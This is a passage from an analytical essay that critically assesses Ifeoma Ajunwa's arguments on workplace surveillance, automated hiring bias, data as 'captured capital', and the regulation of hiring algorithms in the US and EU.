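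Ajunwa also told Zuckerman that wellness programmes and life insurance both came out of the eugenics movement, which sought to improve the human population by controlling who had children. As evidence, she cited a meeting at the insurer MetLife where, she said, participants discussed life insurance for workers as a "trojan horse" for medical tests that would show who was unfit and should lose their job.

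The history doesn't support this claim about origins. Life insurance companies existed in the 18th century, long before Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Ajunwa's own 2017 article traces the idea of wellness to a doctor, Halbert Dunn, in the 1950s, and its popularity with companies to the 1970s. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that some eugenicists promoted the medical screening of workers. Irving Fisher, an economist and prominent eugenicist, helped found the Life Extension Institute in 1913, and MetLife paid for it to examine policyholders. But that history doesn't make today's gym discounts a eugenic project.

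### Whether monitoring makes people more productive

Employers mostly justify monitoring by saying it raises output. Ajunwa told Zuckerman that research doesn't support this claim, and that surveillance reduces workers' autonomy and can make them less creative and "sometimes less productive". She cites a study of factory workers in China by Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School. By her account, workers who felt too closely watched did exactly what managers expected and stopped using the quicker methods they had worked out themselves. She calls workers' departures from the official method "practical drift".

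Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) supports her. He hung curtains around some production lines in a huge mobile phone factory so that managers could no longer watch, and output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%. But the workers could still see each other, and the factory still counted the phones they made. The experiment is therefore good evidence against standing over people while they work, but much weaker evidence against measuring their output. Practical drift isn't always an improvement, either. The term comes from Scott Snook's study of how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994.

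Later research suggests that monitoring usually makes little difference to output. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 meta-analysis by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, which combined studies of more than 23,000 people. The analysis found no correlation between monitoring and performance, but monitoring of any kind tended to increase stress. The psychologist Cornelius König reached a similar view of performance in a 2025 review. He thinks workers may briefly try harder but soon get used to the monitoring and return to their old routines.

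Monitoring can have large effects in both directions even when the average effect is close to zero. A 2020 study found that truck drivers with electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed their legal driving hours but more likely to crash. An Australian mining company reported that headbands tracking brainwaves had cut fatigue-related accidents almost to zero. In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20% after they got unexplained permission to turn the monitoring off, but not when they were told the permission was a reward for their impressive work. This suggests that monitoring can raise output, but that managers can get the same result by praising workers.

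The most awkward example for Ajunwa is in her own article. UPS fitted its trucks with about 200 sensors in 2009, and within four years it was delivering 1.4 million more packages a day with 1,000 fewer drivers. There was no comparison group, so the sensors may not account for the whole change, and according to the article many drivers broke safety rules to keep up. Still, it is hard to believe that UPS's knowing about every unauthorised break made no difference. Ajunwa is right that employers have little reason to expect monitoring to raise productivity in general, but the claim that it generally lowers productivity is not well supported. There is stronger evidence that it makes workers miserable.

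### Captured capital

An employer might want monitoring data even if monitoring did nothing for output. Zuckerman told Ajunwa about meeting leaders of the United Auto Workers roughly ten years earlier. One of them said that companies were filming workers' movements to train robots. The leader asked whether the workers had any right to those movements, and Zuckerman did not know.

In *AI and Captured Capital*, an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, Ajunwa (2025) defines captured capital as data "siphoned from workers both knowingly and unknowingly" as part of the employment bargain. The data is "captured" because workers who need the job can't easily refuse to provide it. It is "capital" because the employer can use it to run the business better, sell it to data brokers, or automate the work. Workers are paid for their labour but not for the data, and they may lose their jobs to machines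 trained on it.

Some of Ajunwa's examples support her argument better than others. The background actors whom film studios scanned are a strong example, since several said they felt unable to refuse and nobody told them how the studios would use their digital copies. The emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, which developers used to train language software, are a weak one, because they became available through a fraud investigation and not because Enron exploited its staff. Ajunwa also asserts that companies want wearables to train robots, and cites Amazon's patented warehouse wristband, which guides a worker's hand to the right bin. Her evidence is that Amazon later unveiled humanoid robots, which doesn't show that data from wristbands trained them.

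American copyright law presents another problem, because it normally treats the employer as the author of what employees produce at work. Ajunwa replies that this rule covers finished products, not the process of making them. That may defeat an employer's copyright claim to a worker's keystrokes, but it doesn't give the worker a claim to them, and employers can often protect a process as a trade secret. Her case is stronger when she asks who should control the data and share in the profits, rather than who owns the data.

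When she spoke to Zuckerman, Ajunwa rejected the idea of letting workers sell their data, because a homeless person might sell all of it for five or ten dollars, out of desperation or without knowing what it was worth. (The transcript credits the idea to "Jarrett Lerner", almost certainly the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.) She suggested instead a tax that would require a company to keep paying a certain amount into a universal basic income fund for each worker it replaces through automation. Otherwise, she argued, the public ends up supporting those workers.

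The tax is one of three proposals in the 2025 essay. Ajunwa also proposes that workers elect data councils to bargain with their employer over what it collects and how it uses the data. The third proposal is collective licensing, modeled on a 2024 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AI company Replica Studios that set minimum terms for copying performers' voices. Because a union negotiates the terms, this avoids the five-dollar sale. Ajunwa acknowledges that data councils may lack expertise and settle for quick money, and that many workers have no union to license anything for them.

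Ajunwa's tax proposal has also become more ambitious and more selective. She now wants the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, to ask its member states to tax companies that plan to automate. The money would go into a worldwide fund, perhaps run jointly with the World Bank, that pays displaced workers a guaranteed income. The income would no longer be universal, because people who keep their jobs would get nothing. They include some of the people she is most concerned about, such as the Kenyan workers in her essay's opening who labelled toxic text for ChatGPT, some for as little as $1.32 an hour. They complained of low pay, but the fund would help them only if they lost the work.

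Ajunwa deliberately doesn't calculate how much employers owe. One worker's data may have almost no value until it is combined with thousands of other people's, while American law mostly values property individually. A tax on automation avoids pricing the data but requires counting the automated jobs. If a call centre with 100 staff trains an AI system on their calls and cuts 40 jobs, it pays the tax on 40 jobs. A new competitor that buys the same system and opens with 60 staff pays nothing, though both companies profit from the same workers' know-how. Taxing the sale or use of the system would apply to both companies, but the government would then have to decide how much of the system's value came from the workers' calls, the calculation Ajunwa wanted to avoid.

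## Her advice to workers, employers and lawmakers

Ajunwa mostly advises workers to limit what their employers can see. In her interview for the Harvard Business School AI Institute, she urged people working from home to keep one laptop only for work and to work behind a closed door if they could afford the space. An employer can look at anything on a laptop it owns. She also told workers to expect surveillance as the norm.

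This advice is sound for anyone who owns a second computer. It would have protected the gay worker and the mother in her own examples, whose private lives showed up in screenshots. It wouldn't have helped Myrna Arias, whose boss had her install a tracking app on the phone she carried all weekend. It also doesn't help a warehouse worker with a quota, because the employer is measuring the work itself. Ajunwa told Zuckerman on Reimagining the Internet that workers feel "essentially powerless" and think they have to accept anything. Her tips work best for office staff with some money and a spare room, but she worries most about other workers.

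Her other piece of advice is for disabled applicants. She told Hendrix that they can request reasonable accommodations for an automated video interview under the Americans with Disabilities Act. A blind applicant, for instance, can't read questions off a screen. But applicants have to know about this right in time, and they have to reveal a disability to the company deciding whether to hire them. Some of the job seekers in Kameswaran and colleagues' study were trying to avoid revealing theirs. The company may also refuse. According to a complaint the American Civil Liberties Union filed in March 2025, a deaf employee of the software company Intuit asked for human captioning in a HireVue interview for a promotion and didn't get it. The feedback on her interview included advice to practise active listening. Intuit and HireVue rejected the allegations.

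### What employers should do

Ajunwa asks employers to audit their hiring systems regularly and correct any bias they find. She told the Harvard hosts that some employers would rather not check, because they would then have to act on what they found. She warned employers that a recent court decision allowed academic researchers to audit such systems even if the employer objected.

She was probably referring to *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a federal judge ruled that researchers who planned to test job sites with fake profiles wouldn't commit a federal crime by breaking the sites' terms of service. The ruling doesn't give researchers access to employers' records. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) describe themselves as the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale, which they attribute to the lack of data.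 A plaintiff's lawyer can demand an employer's records in court, and so is a greater threat than a researcher to an employer who prefers not to look.

She also tells employers to distrust vendors who promise unbiased hiring, and recent testing supports her. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports that two recruitment platforms gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts and scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones, even when the AI versions left out obvious information. Two platforms are a small sample, but a buyer could run the same test before signing a contract. A tool that gives identical CVs different scores is unreliable, whether or not it is biased.

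Her advice to collect less data is harder to combine with auditing. An employer can't compare outcomes by sex, race or disability without collecting that information. The usual solution is to ask for it on a voluntary form that hiring managers never see.

### Rawls and the burden of proof

Ajunwa bases her case for regulation on John Rawls, whom she calls "perhaps my favorite legal philosopher". Behind his "veil of ignorance", people choose society's rules without knowing their own place in it. Ajunwa simplifies this a little when she tells Hendrix to imagine being the least advantaged person. She says the designer of a hiring system should ask, from that position, whether the system could cause harm and how to reduce that harm.

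Rawls thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would protect whoever ended up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi argued that they would instead choose whatever gave the best outcome on average. On Harsanyi's view, a hiring tool that served most applicants well and failed a few autistic ones might be acceptable. Rawls has a stronger answer than the one Ajunwa uses. He ranked fair equality of opportunity above his principle about the worst off, so a tool's efficiency couldn't make up for shutting some people out of jobs.

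The veil also affects who should have to prove what in court. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows two kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting a woman because she is a woman. Disparate impact requires no intent. The plaintiff shows, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. Even if it does, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

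Ajunwa told Zuckerman that suing over an automated hiring system is "frankly a losing game for the plaintiff" because the statistical burden is so high. A rejected applicant knows only her own result, and she usually can't demand other applicants' results from the employer or the vendor until a judge has let her case go ahead.

*Mobley v. Workday* suggests that challenging hiring software in court is hard but not hopeless. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software without success. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued in February 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let his disparate impact claims proceed and held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective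 action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and the second came more than two years after Mobley sued.

Ajunwa would add a third claim, discrimination per se. An applicant who noticed something "egregious" about a hiring system could sue, and the employer would have to prove that the system didn't discriminate. Employers already have to justify their practices once a plaintiff produces the statistics, so the main change is that the plaintiff wouldn't need the statistics first. But it is unclear what counts as egregious, and an applicant who never gets a reply hasn't seen anything to base a claim on.

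Her 2020 article proposes a more workable version, in which an employer's failure to audit and correct its system counts as initial evidence of intent to discriminate. She borrows the idea from tort law, where breaking a safety statute can itself establish negligence. It is much easier for a court to check whether an audit took place than to decide what is egregious. Ajunwa suggested to Zuckerman that reinterpreting Title VII might be enough. That is optimistic, since Congress wrote the plaintiff's initial burden in disparate impact cases into the statute in 1991 and would probably have to create any easier route.

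### A safe harbor for employers who audit

Ajunwa told NPR that the federal government should require audits of automated hiring systems, and then give companies a safe harbor, a period in which to fix problems "without necessarily being liable". Without a safe harbor, a company has a good reason not to commission an audit, because the audit creates evidence against the company. The safe harbor can be reconciled with discrimination per se if the per se claim applies to employers who fail to audit.

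The conflict is over people the tool has already rejected. Suppose an audit in March finds that a hiring tool has been turning away women with career gaps, and the company has until September to fix it. A woman rejected in February now has strong evidence, but the safe harbor may protect the company from her claim. She generally has 180 days to file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), or 300 in most states, so her deadline could pass before a long safe harbor ends.

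Ajunwa did not specify in her comments to NPR how far the safe harbor should extend. Lawmakers could limit it to protection from fines and government lawsuits, or make the company reconsider everyone the faulty tool rejected. Reconsidering those applicants would require their applications, which Ajunwa wants hiring systems to keep. Federal rules already tell employers to keep application forms for a year, so where rejected applications are missing, enforcement may be part of the problem.

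### Marketing claims and a Worker Bill of Rights

Ajunwa also wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, to act against vendors' claims about hiring software. She argued for this in a WIRED op-ed, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Unfair automated hiring systems are everywhere* (2023) summarises. Nobody would have to find a rejected applicant and prove discrimination, because vendors must have evidence for what they advertise. The FTC used this approach in December 2024 against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias.

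She went further with Hendrix, saying the FTC could require audits before a hiring system goes on sale. That would be much harder, because the agency would normally need a formal rule, which takes years, and its power over deception doesn't cover a vendor who makes no promises about bias.

Ajunwa testified on 5 February 2020 at a House hearing on protecting workers' civil rights in the digital age, where she proposed a Worker Bill of Rights. She told Zuckerman it would inform workers of their rights over how employers collect and use their data. It would also limit surveillance. The limits are more valuable than the information, since Arias lost her job even though she knew about the tracking and objected to it.

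### Whether audits would work

The objection about cost is the easiest to answer. Ajunwa told the Harvard hosts that the government could require vendors to design their systems so that an audit takes an hour or less. An hour is realistic for calculating selection rates, which takes only simple arithmetic once the data exist. Checking whether a tool's criteria predict good work takes far longer, and a firm with 20 applicants will learn little from its own rates. It would often make more sense to require the vendor to do the audit.

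But a vendor's overall figures can hide discrimination. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For one job, the software advances 30 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones, and for the other it does the reverse. Each group's overall rate is 40%, so an audit of the combined figures would show no disparity.

Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in real data. They studied 4 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's algorithms. When they examined each position separately, 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on their group. These disparities disappeared when the researchers pooled the data. They also found that more applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the decisions were independent.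 An employer that audits only its own applicants can't detect this pattern across employers, so regulators would need results for each position and for the vendor as a whole.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Ajunwa called the law "a step in the right direction" that month, but wanted to see how well it worked. It has worked badly. Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* (2024) that only 18 of the 391 employers they checked had posted an audit. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify.

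The city hardly checked whether employers complied. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years. The law also sets no score that a tool must reach, and it often lets employers rely on audits that pool several companies' data. Bommasani and colleagues saw the disparities disappear when data was pooled this way. Ajunwa therefore needs to specify what the compulsory audits she calls for must measure and who will check them, though none of this is an argument against a well-designed mandate.

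Ajunwa answers critics who say regulation will hold back innovation by saying that she is no Luddite and that the right rules could make automated hiring a boon to anti-discrimination efforts. Avery and colleagues found that the AI tool they tested rated women more favorably than professional recruiters did, which makes the critics' objection harder to dismiss. If only employers who use AI have to audit, some may go back to recruiters whose bias nobody measures. The obvious remedy is to make all employers report selection rates, however they hire. Ajunwa's remark that the human mind is the worst black box is consistent with this, though her proposals are about automated systems.

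### From existing agencies to an AI Commission

In 2019 Ajunwa called for "new laws and mandates" in *The New York Times*, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Beware automated hiring* (2019). By July 2023 she was advising Congress to take its time. She told Hendrix that AI was changing so quickly that a law could be out of date in three to five years. She favoured a "somewhat slow process" of listening and deliberation towards a comprehensive federal law, with agencies such as the FTC acting in the meantime.

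In April 2026 the *Georgetown Law Journal* published her proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act, with sample language, and an accompanying commission. The Berkman Klein Center quotes her description of a "coordinative agency" that would work with others but have "final authority over all A.I. related concerns". That October she told Boles that American law was "obsessed with *ex post* enforcement", meaning lawsuits after something terrible has happened. She wanted more *ex ante* regulation, with rules in place before anyone needs them. She added that governance can't be left to the legislature alone, and that universities and AI designers also have a part in it.

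The main change is who would be in charge, since the pre-sale audits she wanted from the FTC in 2023 were also rules made before harm occurs. A commission would partly solve the problem of outdated laws that she raised earlier, because an agency can usually revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute. But it would be hard for the commission to both coordinate other agencies and have final authority over them. If the EEOC thought a hiring tool discriminated and the commission disagreed, the commission would presumably win. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, points out that any new agency would need a defined jurisdiction and might have to take over work from existing ones. So many employers, banks and hospitals now use AI that "all A.I. related concerns" would hardly limit the commission's jurisdiction.

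Poland has tried a version of this with a new commission, which interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* describes as the country's only market surveillance authority under the EU's AI Act. Its job is narrower than the one Ajunwa has in mind, because it enforces rules the EU has already written. Proposals in Washington are weaker still. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds planned a commission to examine federal AI policy (Rundle, 2026, *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*), and another bipartisan bill would create a panel to advise Congress, according to News From The States.

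Recent events suggest a more serious problem with final authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules as far as the law allowed, and the EEOC told its staff to close such cases by the end of September. Title VII didn't change, so people like Mobley can still sue. A single commission with final authority over AI could do much more damage under a hostile president, particularly if its decisions overrode state law.

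### State laws and Europe

The states have moved closer to Ajunwa's proposals than Congress has. Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which resembles her record-keeping rule. Courts there may also consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers some of the incentive to test that a safe harbor would. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, and has required them to tell workers about its use. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it in 2025.

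Ajunwa told Hendrix that she didn't want Americans' protection to depend on where they lived. But a national rule could remove state protections without replacing them. The House passed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate stripped it out, and supporters tried again that November through a defence bill. Such proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds little agreement on what the term means, except that such laws don't single out AI. Illinois's AI provisions, for example, are hard to classify because they are part of a general civil rights statute.

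In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. According to Baker Botts' *March 2026* (2026), the order doesn't itself invalidate any state law, but it provides for federal lawsuits against state laws and for conditions on federal funding. It also told the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and it criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a law that might have this effect. Ajunwa had wanted the FTC to challenge vendors who falsely claimed to have removed bias, but the order raises the possibility of using the same law against states that require vendors to remove it.

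The EU's AI Act is the closest existing law to the *ex ante* regulation Ajunwa described to Boles. It classes software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk, so providers must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight before they sell it. It has also banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025, which addresses much of her objection to grading faces.

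The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. In March, EU governments proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the AI Policy Intelligence Brief's *The World's Most Ambitious AI Law Is Already Retreating* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May that postponed some deadlines but kept the core obligations, LexBlog reports. The deal also covers the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, which matters for disability because employers often have no data to audit. Enforcement is also behind. Only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities by early 2026, according to interface.
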